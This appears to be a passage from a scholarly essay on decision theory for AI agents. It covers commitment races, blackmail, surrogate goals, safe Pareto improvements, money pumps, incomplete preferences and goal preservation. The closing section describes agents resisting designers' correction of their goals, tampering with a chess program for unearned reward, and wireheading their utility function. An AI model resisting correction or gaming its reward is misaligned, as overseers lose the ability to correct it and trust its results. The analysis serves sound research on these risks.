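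A resolute agent could plan to demand 80 dollars only until it learns that its opponent has demanded 80 too. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni 2026) considers this idea for two AI systems that each demand 60 per cent of some resource. The plan may not help, because an opponent that knows the agent will back down has a reason to demand more. Gauthier's 1994 test would prevent the deadlock, since refusing the last 20 dollars leaves the agent worse off than if it had made no commitment. But an agent that follows the test will get only 20 dollars from anyone who can commit to demanding 80.

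### Committing before thinking

When two opposing agents can both make commitments, each has a reason to commit first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and if one visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other must swerve or crash. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents that choose only by expected consequences will race to make commitments of this kind. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if giving in is now its best option, even if the threat was malicious. It also makes threats whenever it expects them to work.

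One agent commits before another, in the sense that matters here, if the other knows about the commitment when it chooses, whichever of them acts earlier in time. An agent that deduces that its opponent will demand 80 is in the same position as one that hears the demand. Thinking about an opponent can therefore weaken an agent's position, and it may do better to commit before it has thought much about anything. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, though fortunately she could not bind herself to do it.

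Agents that only want to protect themselves can face the same problem. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit early to punishing bullies but have different standards for a fair division. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

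The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both divide 100 dollars evenly if the agents value every dollar equally. But suppose the second agent has no use for more than 50 dollars. The Nash solution still gives each agent 50. The first agent could gain at most 100 and the second at most 50, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 66.67 and 33.33, which is two-thirds of the maximum for each. If each agent insists on the solution that favours it, their demands add up to 116.67 and each will punish the other for bullying.

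One objection is that ruinous fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its code. He is not certain the problem is big, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on it.

### Why updatelessness does not end the race

Updateless decision theory (UDT) may not solve the problem if an agent's prior is poor. An updateless agent gives in to a commitment only if its prior favoured a policy of doing so. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and an agent with a poor prior will make poor ones.

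Suppose an agent believes there are two kinds of opponent, readers and stubborn opponents. Readers examine the agent's policy and demand 80 if it would accept 20, but otherwise accept 20 themselves. Stubborn opponents demand 80 whatever the agent's policy. If a fraction *r* of opponents are readers, a policy of always demanding 80 is worth 80*r* and accepting 20 is worth 20, so the agent should demand 80 if *r* is above a quarter. Two updateless agents that both put *r* at 0.5 will therefore demand 80, each expecting 40, and both will get nothing.

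Bargaining agents could try to learn more about each other before making demands. But an agent that gives in when it finds that its opponent is stubborn gives any opponent that can read it a reason to become stubborn. The agent has to decide in advance whether to let its demand depend on what it learns, and it can base that decision only on its prior beliefs.

Defenders of UDT can reply that information never harms an updateless agent, because its policy already determines how it will use what it learns. The agent therefore has no need to avoid learning things. But this does not help two agents whose policies are to demand 80 whatever they learn.

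Another suggestion is that an agent should update on the results of its own calculations but not on its observations. It would then have no reason to stop thinking, and it would still pay the driver who took it home. However, an opponent that committed before doing any calculations could exploit it.

A more promising reply is to sometimes refuse unfair demands. If an opponent demands 80 of 100 dollars and the agent accepts the remaining 20 with probability 0.6, the demand is worth only 0.6 × 80 = 48 dollars to the opponent, less than an even split. Refusing only some of the time also limits the damage when the two sides disagree about what is fair. An agent that thinks 50 is fair can accept a demand for 66.67 with probability 0.74, which makes the demand worth slightly less than 50 while still usually reaching a deal. But this policy deters only opponents that foresee it. Against one that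 has already committed to demanding 80, the agent expects 12 dollars instead of the 20 it would get by giving in.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent can resist its opponent's influence by not simulating the opponent until it has committed itself. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the weaker claim that the proposed solution would keep a small overlap between two commitments from leading to disaster. Greater intelligence may not help much either. It makes agents better at reaching agreements, but it also makes their opponents better at getting a larger share, much as a stronger chess program is no more likely to beat a copy of itself.

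Changing goals does not avoid the problem. An agent deciding whether to acquire a horror of small shares has to rely on the same beliefs about its opponents, and if those beliefs are wrong, it will be stuck with the new goal.

### Refusing blackmail

Suppose a blackmailer threatens to do 60 worth of harm to a victim unless the victim pays 30. If blackmailers always target victims that would pay, each of those victims loses 30. A victim known never to pay loses 60 only if somebody threatens it anyway and carries out the threat, so refusing is better if the chance of this is below one-half. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI system could protect itself by changing its utility function so that giving in to blackmail would be very bad for it. A policy of refusing gives the same protection if blackmailers can see it equally clearly.

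It is hard to say exactly what the agent should refuse. Miller and colleagues note that someone who insists on at least 80 of the 100 dollars seems close to a blackmailer, but someone who asks for 50 does not, and neither does a barista who will not hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95.

We might identify blackmail by asking whether the other party would still do what it threatens if it had no hope of influencing anyone. The barista would still keep the coffee if nobody paid for it, whereas a blackmailer usually gains nothing from the harm itself. This test works less well when two agents are dividing 100 dollars. An agent that turns down 50 dollars because it wants 80 gives up money, which makes sense only if its refusal might influence someone. But the same is true of an agent that turns down 20 because it wants 50. To call only the first a blackmailer, we need a standard of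 fair division, and agents may disagree about the standard.

An agent that changes its goal has to build this distinction into the new goal. If it came to hate all concessions, it might refuse to bribe an enemy to become an ally, even when the bribe was a good bargain. An updateless agent doesn't need a definition of blackmail. It can compare paying with refusing for each kind of demand, using its beliefs about how others would respond. It buys the latte because refusing to pay would not get it free coffee, and it refuses the blackmailer because a policy of refusing prevents most threats. A policy is therefore more flexible than a simple new goal, though the choice of policy still depends on the agent's prior.

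### Surrogate goals

Even an agent with a good policy will sometimes have a threat carried out against it. A *surrogate goal* is meant to limit the damage. The agent comes to care about something harmless, so that others target that with their threats instead of what it originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a year later.

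In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice, who wants to stay alive, comes to care strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and the extortionist makes the sphere, she survives.

Miller and colleagues describe an AI system that wants as many paperclips as possible and expects to meet enemies, so it makes itself hate green paperclips. Suppose it has 1,000 paperclips, and an enemy could either destroy 500 of them or, with the same effort, make 400 green ones. If each green paperclip now counts as −2, destroying 500 lowers the system's score to 500, and making 400 green ones lowers it to 200. An enemy that wants to do as much harm as possible will make the green ones, leaving 1,400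 paperclips.

Suppose an extortionist demands 200 paperclips to melt down for scrap. If each green paperclip counts as −2, a threat to make 400 of them is as bad as a threat to destroy 800 paperclips, so the system would give in more often than if the threat were to destroy 500. Baumann thinks a surrogate goal should be "threatener-neutral", making threats neither more nor less attractive to the threatener. In this example, each green paperclip should count as −1.25, so that making 400 of them is as bad as destroying 500 paperclips.

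| Outcome | Paperclips in existence | Score with the surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The system hands over 200 | 800 | 800 |
| The system refuses and the extortionist destroys 500 | 500 | 500 |
| The system refuses and the extortionist makes 400 green ones | 1,400 | 500 |

If the system gives in nine times out of ten, threats to destroy paperclips leave an average of 0.9 × 800 + 0.1 × 500 = 770 paperclips, while threats to make green ones leave an average of 0.9 × 800 + 0.1 × 1,400 = 860. The system can give the extortionist a reason to prefer threatening to make green paperclips by valuing each one at very slightly below −1.25.

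The extortionist also has to believe that the system's goal has changed. The system should not waste resources hunting down green paperclips that have nothing to do with threats, so Baumann suggests a surrogate goal that takes effect only when somebody makes a threat. Finding the right weight for the surrogate goal is also difficult because, as Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, one side or the other usually does not know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is.

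### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal can be a *safe Pareto improvement*, a term Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. This is a change in how agents bargain that leaves nobody worse off and can leave somebody better off, however they would have bargained without it. The last condition matters because agents may disagree about how they would have bargained. Two drivers playing Chicken could toss a coin to decide who swerves, but neither will agree if each expects the other to swerve anyway.

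*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how such players can improve their results without settling this disagreement. In its version of Chicken, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose to concede, because it always does better by swerving.

Before playing, both players privately write down "dare" or "swerve" and commit to acting on the combined result. If the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", each does what it wrote, and the first gives the second 3 of the 8 it receives. Similar arrangements cover the other combinations.

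| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons for daring or swerving as before. If they choose as they would have in the original game, the agreement can't leave either of them worse off, and neither has to want anything new. If the commitments are of the kind that *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers, which others can check afterwards, nobody needs to inspect a player's mind either.

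This method does not work for dividing the 100 dollars. In every outcome except deadlock, the agents already share all the money, so no change could make one better off without making the other worse off. The method must therefore leave those payoffs unchanged. But if a rule that multiplies payoffs by one number and adds another leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves all of them unchanged, including the zeros from deadlock. Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by having the players sell an outsider a security whose value depends on what they write down. They show that this can help in almost any game in which the players' total payoff varies.

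Agents can also keep their demands but renegotiate if those demands conflict. DiGiovanni and colleagues develop this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each ends up at least as well off as if it had given in completely. For example, if two agents each demand 80 of 100 dollars, each would get at least 20.

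However, this protection could encourage agents to demand more. If each agent gets 20 in a deadlock, an agent that demands 80 does as well as a flexible agent against a stubborn opponent, and better against a flexible one. Two agents that would otherwise have got 50 each might then both demand 80 and get as little as 20 each. DiGiovanni therefore expects agents to agree to renegotiation only if it does not lead their opponents to demand more.

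It is unclear how to apply this condition. For example, an agent might demand 60 per cent whether or not its opponent agrees to renegotiate, but might have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known beforehand that its opponent would refuse. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the opponent should object to this.

### Having the goal or acting as if one had it

Oesterheld and Conitzer focused on representatives that play a game with altered payoffs, which amounts to giving them different goals. In later work on written choices and renegotiation, only the agents' actions change. The paperclip system could likewise keep its original goal and adopt a policy of giving in to threats to make 400 green paperclips exactly as often as it gives in to threats to destroy 500. DiGiovanni calls such a policy "concession-equivalent" and notes that it does not require broadly changing the agent's preferences. If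 extortionists can see the policy, they have the same reason to threaten to make green paperclips, so the system can expect the same 860.

The policy creates another commitment problem. The system has to hand over 200 paperclips to prevent the creation of 400 green ones, which would be very good by its original goal. If it reconsidered when threatened, it would refuse, and an extortionist that foresaw this would go back to threatening destruction. An updateless system would keep to the policy because 860 is better than 770. Baumann likewise notes that an updateless agent can respond to threats as if it had the surrogate goal, without modifying itself.

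*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of getting language models to behave like this. In each of its 101 scenarios, somebody threatens a user. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory and threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours if the owner refuses. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of money instead. The model should give in equally often to both threats.

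The method that worked best overall had three steps. The model checked whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and then decided whether to give in after seeing only the rewritten version. That decision did not require the model to have any goal about burning money. This method matched the model's usual responses about as well as fine-tuning did, and much better than instructing the model to adopt the surrogate goal. It also had the fewest side effects. When money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, the model's choices changed by roughly 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent after fine-tuning.

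The experiment used older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Its results are good evidence that a policy can imitate a surrogate goal in simple cases where the only choices are to give in or refuse. It did not test whether an extortionist would trust the policy enough to change its threat.

Extortionists might find a changed goal easier to trust than a policy. DiGiovanni asks whether it would be enough to give an AI system a surrogate goal and let it do all the bargaining, since others could then check its goal instead of predicting how it would respond to threats nobody has made. A real surrogate goal would also make the system more careful about its own demands. A system that follows only a policy and still likes green paperclips gains if bargaining fails and its opponent makes some, so it has a reason to demand too much. Its policy would have to limit its demands as well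 as set its responses to threats.

A changed goal can also be unstable. Once the system hates green paperclips, it has a reason to protect itself with another surrogate goal, or to stop hating them so that nobody can use them against it. According to Baumann, Yudkowsky thinks surrogate goals fail for this reason. Baumann thinks the agent could solve the problem if it also cared about keeping its new goal. An updateless system doesn't have this problem because it never changed its goal.

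A policy cannot replace the new goal against the enemies that Miller and colleagues describe, who want to harm the system and make no demands. If they can tell that it only acts as if it hated green paperclips, they will destroy 500 ordinary ones instead of making green ones. To get them to make green paperclips, the system must either really hate green paperclips or deceive its enemies. Policy fairness fails here, as it did with the man who gave away marbles. By the system's original goal, the change is worth 900 paperclips, the difference between 1,400 and 500. But this gain depends on the enemies wanting to frustrate the system's present goal. If they know its history and want to frustrate its original goal, they will still destroy the 500.

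## Must conflicting or shifting preferences be repaired?

The hitchhiker and the deterrence agent have orderly, stable preferences, and their difficulties come from what someone else expects of them. An agent can also have a commitment problem with itself. If its preferences conflict, or will shift at a moment it can foresee, it may be unable to rely on its own later choices, and a dealer who makes the right offers can take its money. The obvious remedy is to put the preferences in order, but defenders of resolute choice reply that the agent can instead make a plan and keep to it.

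### Preferences that run in a circle

A *money pump* is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. An agent is most exposed to a money pump if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the version that *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on, this agent owns A and a dealer makes it up to three offers. The agent can first pay a dollar to keep A and end the dealing. If it refuses, it can swap A for B, and if it refuses that too, it can swap A for C.

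The agent can lose money here because it reasons backward, although such foresight protects agents from many bad trades. At the third offer it would take C, which it prefers to A. The second offer is therefore effectively a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less a dollar. If the agent still prefers A to B when keeping A costs a dollar, it pays. It could have kept both A and the dollar by refusing all three offers.

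A resolute agent can plan to refuse all three offers, but it then has to turn down C at the end while preferring C to A. Its preferences don't give it enough reason to choose this plan either, because it would rather end with C than A, B than C, and A than B. They count clearly only against paying for what it already has. An agent with circular preferences therefore needs something besides those preferences to choose a plan, and if it always does what it prefers at each step, it must break the circle or keep paying. Among cases of internal conflict, this one comes closest to requiring an agent to repair its preferences.

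### Options an agent cannot rank

An agent's preferences are *incomplete* if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But adding a dollar to the egg may not settle the choice. Philosophers call this insensitivity to small improvements a preferential gap.

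Suppose an agent with this gap owns the egg and a dollar. It may swap them for the album, since it does not prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. It may then swap the album for the egg alone, since it does not prefer the album to the egg. It has now lost a dollar, though neither trade went against its preferences.

This agent did not have to trade, however. Thornley proposes that it never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and a dollar, it will not accept the egg alone, so it keeps the album. It still has no preference between the egg and the album, and if it had never owned the extra dollar, it could have chosen either.

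The policy also never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows what offers are coming, can predict its own choices, and has transitive preferences (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z). For the policy to make it do so, the agent would have to turn down some option X, later reject Y because it is worse than X, and choose Z even though it is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would also be worse than X. An agent that foresaw this would have kept X, so it would never face the choice between Y and Z.

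This is a much milder form of resolute choice than the hitchhiker needs. The hitchhiker pays even though it would prefer to keep the money, whereas the agent with the album only has to settle a choice that its preferences leave open.

### Gustafsson's longer pump

Gustafsson still objects. When the agent has the album and is offered the egg, the extra dollar is gone whatever it does, so he sees nothing irrational in accepting. He argues that since the two trades together are irrational and the second is not at fault, the first must be. He also holds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent actually does later. He concludes that the agent should refuse the first trade even if it is certain that it would refuse the second.

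An agent this cautious keeps its egg and its dollar, but Gustafsson builds a longer money pump that exploits its caution. We can adapt this pump to an agent that owns the egg and two dollars, and that has no preference between the egg and the album even when a couple of dollars is added to either.

| Offer | If the agent accepts, it ends with | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | The egg and $1 | It gets the second offer |
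| Second | The egg alone | It gets the third offer |
| Third | The album and $1 | It gets the fourth offer |
| Fourth | The album alone | It keeps the egg and $2 |

At the fourth offer, the agent might accept or refuse. If it refuses the third offer, it could therefore end up with the album alone, which is worse than the album and a dollar, and it could not end up with anything it prefers to the album and a dollar. So it would cautiously accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the egg alone and the album with a dollar, and the agent might choose either. Refusing the first offer thus risks leaving it with the egg alone and cannot get it anything it prefers to the egg and a dollar. So it accepts the first offer and loses a dollar for nothing.

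Thornley's policy stops this reasoning at the last step. An agent that has turned down the album and a dollar will not take the album alone, so it refuses the fourth offer. It also will not take the egg alone at the second offer, because it has already turned down the egg and a dollar. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to the egg and two dollars or to the album and one dollar. Neither is worse than the egg and a dollar, so caution no longer gives the agent a reason to accept. If it compares whole plans at the start, it will see that keeping the egg and both dollars is better than accepting.

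Gustafsson replies that the agent has no reason to follow the policy at the fourth offer. The agent's only reason for not planning to take the album alone was that it could have had the album and a dollar. That option is now gone, and the agent does not prefer the egg and two dollars to the album.

This may show that taking the album would not be irrational, but it does not show that refusing it would be. Thornley needs only that refusing is permissible, because he is asking whether capable AI systems will end up with complete preferences, not whether rationality demands them. A system that may choose either way at every gap can consistently choose in ways that avoid a loss. Gustafsson also seems too strict in claiming that the agent should refuse the first trade even when it is certain of its later choice. He accepts that the rationality of a choice can depend on what the agent believes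 it will do later, and an agent with good evidence that it keeps to its policy has no loss to guard against.

### Does an agent gain by completing its preferences?

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who write about AI alignment, argue that an agent with incomplete preferences does better by committing itself to complete ones. According to Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), they think incomplete preferences lead an agent to choose strategies that are worse, by its own standards, than others it could have chosen.

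An agent could gain by committing to a rate of exchange between things it values. Suppose an agent likes apples and oranges but has no rate of exchange between them, and keeps what it has unless it gets an offer it prefers. A coin toss will decide whether somebody offers it three apples for one orange or three oranges for one apple. It would refuse either offer, since each means more of one fruit and less of the other. If it had committed before the toss to valuing an apple and an orange equally, it would accept whichever offer came. Its expected gain would be 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 apple and, by the same calculation, 1 orange. Even an agent with no rate of exchange would prefer an extra apple and an extra orange, on average, to neither.

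But the agent can get this gain by planning to accept both offers, without deciding what an apple is worth in oranges. Its mistake was to judge each offer separately and to favour what it already had. Petersen generalises the point with a rule for choosing plans. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are still open and that its preferences do not rule out, and picks any of these that was not worse than another of them at an earlier step. Petersen proves that an agent with incomplete preferences never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain if it follows this rule.

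The proof for an agent that simply makes a new plan at each step assumes that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. This assumption fails in the hitchhiker's commitment problem, because the driver stops only for someone who is going to pay. For such cases, Petersen turns to sophisticated choice, which keeps the agent's plans consistent but leaves the hitchhiker in the desert, whether or not the hitchhiker's preferences are complete.

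Another worry is that the policy in effect completes the agent's preferences. Once the agent has given up the egg and a dollar for the album, it will never swap the album for the egg, just as if it preferred the album. After enough trades, it might behave exactly like an agent without gaps. Petersen calls this trammelling. It would matter to Thornley, who hopes that gaps can stop an AI system from caring about when people shut it down.

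Petersen replies with the example of a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. When an agent knows its options from the start, its later choices only carry out a plan it was free not to pick. This answer does not cover options the agent had never thought of. For some of those cases, Petersen proves that the agent's behaviour can come to resemble complete preferences only up to a permanent limit, and only when new options appear.

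So an agent does not need to repair the gaps in its preferences to avoid losing money. It might still find repair convenient, because the policy requires it to remember what it has turned down, and an agent with a complete ranking does not have to. But completing the ranking would mean making up an exchange rate between eggs and wedding albums.

### A gamble in two stages

McClennen developed resolute choice largely to defend agents whose preferences violate expected utility theory. Suppose that an agent prefers a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, but prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Many people do. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the second preference implies that U($3,000) is greater than 0.8 × U($4,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

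0.25 × U($3,000) > 0.2 × U($4,000)

which contradicts the first preference.

The conflict appears when the gamble has two stages. The agent has a 25 per cent chance of reaching the second stage, and otherwise gets nothing. At the second stage, it chooses between $3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Planning to take the risk therefore gives it a 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 per cent chance of $4,000 at the start, and planning to take the certain money gives it a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The agent starts out preferring the plan to take the risk, but prefers the certain money once it reaches the second stage.

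Suppose the agent starts with a ticket worth $3,000 if it survives, and that a few dollars do not change the agent's preferences. Before the first stage, a dealer will charge a dollar to swap this ticket for the riskier one. After that stage, the dealer will charge another dollar to swap them back.

| Agent | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Exchanges the ticket, then exchanges it back | 25% chance of gaining $2,998, otherwise loses $1 |
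| Sophisticated | Keeps the original ticket | 25% chance of gaining $3,000, otherwise $0 |
| Sophisticated, with a binding device that costs $5 | Exchanges the ticket and binds itself to keep the new one | 20% chance of gaining $3,994, otherwise loses $6 |
| Resolute | Exchanges the ticket and keeps the new one | 20% chance of gaining $3,999, otherwise loses $1 |

The myopic agent loses money whether or not it survives, and if it survives, it has paid $2 to get back the ticket it started with. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would exchange the ticket back, so it does not pay for the first exchange. It avoids the sure loss without changing its preferences, but it must either accept a gamble it likes less or pay to bind itself. The resolute agent gets the gamble it wanted at the start and saves the $5.

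This supports resolute choice more strongly against precommitment than against sophisticated choice alone. Compared with the agent that buys the device, the resolute agent is $5 better off both before and after the first stage. But compared with the agent that keeps its original ticket, it is better off only according to its earlier preferences. After surviving the first stage, it has an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 when it would rather have $3,000 for certain. Resolute choice therefore meets McClennen's condition that both the earlier and the later self should gain only when the alternative is to pay for a device.

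The agent could instead repair its preferences, either by coming to prefer the 25 per cent chance of $3,000 at the start or by coming to prefer the risk after it survives. Either change would remove the conflict but would hardly change the agent's final goals, since it wants money throughout and would change only how it ranks gambles. In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) similarly distinguishes preferences among the things an agent can choose from the more basic desires behind them. She thinks decision theorists are wrong to judge acts by those preferences, and that the same desires may permit more than one ranking.

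Thoma concludes that instrumental rationality requires orderly preferences only of agents that also want their ways of choosing to be stable over time and across situations. An agent without that desire can leave its preferences as they are and rely on foresight or a plan. Repairing them would only be a convenience, sparing the agent the trouble of keeping a resolution or the expense of a commitment device.

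### Temptation

The preferences in the two-stage gamble shift because the agent has survived a risk. In cases of temptation, preferences shift only temporarily. In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Thoma imagines taking a coffee break and wanting to watch one episode of a television show. She would rather watch none than two, because watching two would keep her from finishing her work. But once she has seen the first, she will prefer to watch another, and after the second she will wish she had stopped at one.

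| Time | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | One episode | None | Two |
| After the first episode | Two | One | None |
| After the second episode | One | None | Two |

A myopic viewer watches two episodes. A sophisticated viewer foresees that one episode would lead to a second, so she watches none, although at every moment she prefers one episode to none. A resolute viewer watches one and stops. This meets McClennen's condition because her earlier and later selves both prefer it to watching none.

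In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton explains how someone might stop at one episode without choosing against her own judgement. He describes a resolution as an intention formed to withstand inclinations that a person expects to have later. Temptation tends to corrupt judgement as well as desire, so if she reconsiders her resolution after the first episode, she will probably decide that a second would be fine. If she doesn't reconsider, she never reaches that verdict, so she can resist the inclination without acting against her considered judgement about what would be best. Holton thinks a habit of not reconsidering such resolutions can be rational, as long as the person does reconsider when circumstances change in ways that matter.

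Holton's account suits a viewer who merely feels tempted to watch another episode. It helps less with the viewer in Thoma's example, who already prefers, all things considered, to watch the second episode. Thoma argues that this viewer's preferences alone cannot make it rational for her to resist.

Thoma finds in Gauthier the proposal that the viewer should follow whichever way of deliberating serves her best. Which way is best depends on which of her preferences we use to judge. Before the break, the best way of deliberating makes her stop after one episode, but after the first episode, the best way lets her watch another. Gauthier points out that even then she may want to watch only one episode tomorrow and on every day after that. Thoma replies that the viewer would do even better, by her present preferences, with a rule that allows an exception just this once.

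This criticism does not apply to Gauthier's farmers, as Thoma notes, or to the hitchhiker, because their preferences stay constant. Gauthier's argument may still fail for them, but not because the standard shifts.

McClennen's appeal to cooperation between earlier and later selves does not rely on a single standard, but Thoma thinks it fails too. If the selves are like separate people, the later one never agreed to the resolution. She compares the later self to a farmer who comes back from a break to find that a neighbour, expecting help in return, has harvested the rest of his field unasked. It might be kind to return the favour, but the farmer's own ends do not require it. If the selves are one person, that person has changed her mind, and keeping the resolution is like insisting on helping a neighbour who no longer wants help.

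This seems right if her later preference reflects what she then really wants, but often it does not. Thoma suggests that a tempted person may want the same things throughout but briefly misjudge which option serves those wants. If the viewer still cares more about finishing her work than about the show, stopping after one episode is rational because it gets her what she wants, and we don't need a theory of resolute choice to explain why. The passing preference can also be the more accurate one. A woman who had resolved to give birth without an epidural may learn during labour what she really cares about.

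Thoma allows one special case in which a resolution might itself make a difference. If the viewer's desires permit either ranking at every moment, sticking to one ranking keeps her from ending up with a break without television, which both rankings place below watching a single episode.

The viewer does not need new final goals in any of these cases. If her desires are stable, she needs only to see them clearly, or to follow Holton's advice and not reconsider her decision until the temptation passes. If her desires change after the first episode, instrumental rationality does not then require her to stop watching. She has a reason to intervene only before the break, when she would want to keep her goals from changing.

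## Does rationality give an agent reason to keep its goals?

The viewer who knows that one episode will change what she wants has a reason to protect her goals before the break begins. Many AI theorists think that nearly every rational agent has such a reason. MacIntosh's rule of smallest revision also relies on this idea, since it assumes that an agent usually serves a goal best by keeping it. If that is right, an agent that changes its goals to solve a commitment problem is making an exception for the sake of some gain; otherwise, the change needs no special justification.

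### The argument for goal preservation

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will have a drive to preserve its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later listed goal preservation among the means that serve a wide range of ends. As *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains the idea, an agent makes its goal more likely to be achieved by ensuring that its future versions pursue the same goal.

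Suppose a system wants to make as many paperclips as possible over the next ten days and can make 10 a day. Today it has two ways of making them, one of which will also turn it into a system that wants only to bake cakes. If it keeps its goal, it will make 100 paperclips. Otherwise it will make 10, and a lot of cakes, which are worthless by its current goal. Seeing that it will make more paperclips if its later self still wants them is enough for the system to avoid the change, even if it isn't fond of its goal.

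This reason is instrumental, so it lapses when adopting a different goal would serve the present one better. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, therefore goes too far in concluding that a system that aims to maximise its utility function will never knowingly alter it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow describes an agent with two buttons that wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing left makes it want only to press right, and pressing right makes it want only to press left. If it has nine presses and always presses the button it wants to at the time, it will press left five times. To keep its present goal throughout, it would have to press right every time, and so would never press left. The deterrence agent may be another exception, and Omohundro himself allowed one for threats.

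Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Most of us could do more of what we want if we were billionaires, but few of us try to become billionaires, because trying would take time and might fail. Likewise, an agent may lose more by guarding a goal than by losing it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that what serves one of an agent's goals may not serve its goals as a whole. The paper is about self-preservation, but the point also applies to keeping goals. If a woman wants both to paint and to raise a family, losing interest in painting might serve her goals best overall, given how much she now cares about each.

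### Foreseeing a change and judging it

Omohundro's reasoning works only for an agent that evaluates the future in a particular way. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that, at each step, acts in the world and chooses its utility function for the next step. It can score between 0 and 1 at each step, and it multiplies a score by γ, a number below 1, for every step it has to wait. If γ is 0.9, the most it can expect in total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

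The agent's *value function* is the formula it uses to score an action together with everything that may follow. Let *u* be its present utility function and *u*′ the one that the action would install. Let π be its present policy and π′ the policy it would follow after the change. Everitt and colleagues compare these value functions:

- Hedonistic: E[*u*′ + γV(π)]
- Ignorant: E[*u* + γV(π)]
- Realistic: E[*u* + γV(π′)]

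E is the average over what might happen, and V is the value of the remaining steps, calculated the same way. A hedonistic agent scores each future outcome by the goal it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present goal but expects to keep acting as it does now, even after it changes itself. A realistic agent also uses its present goal but foresees that it will act on the new one.

Everitt and colleagues describe a system that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug lets it enter a command that makes its utility function always return 1. Suppose it would average a reward of 0.6 per step if it kept playing as before, but only 0.1 after the command, because how it played would no longer affect its utility. With γ at 0.9, the agents would value the rest of the game as follows.

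| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects to follow | Value without the command | Value after the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Its present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The new policy | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent enters the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that always installing a utility function that returns 1 is an optimal policy for such an agent, and they find the same result when the agent foresees how it will behave afterwards. The ignorant agent has no reason to enter or avoid the command, so it may enter it by accident and ruin itself. The realistic agent refuses, because a future self that is content with any position would lose at chess.

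Their main theorem is that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will install only policies that act equally well by its original utility function in every situation it actually reaches. Suppose the agent was about to install a policy that would choose badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, so the new policy has a lower expected utility than the old one, and an agent that picks the best action would not install it. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

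The theorem gives an agent a direct reason to preserve its conduct, but only an indirect reason to preserve its goal. A realistic agent might acquire a new utility function that led to the same acts, just as an updateless agent can be indifferent to a harmless change. It might also tamper with the chess program to receive rewards for games it had not won, since that would change the input to its utility function, not the function itself. If its designers gave it the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct that goal.

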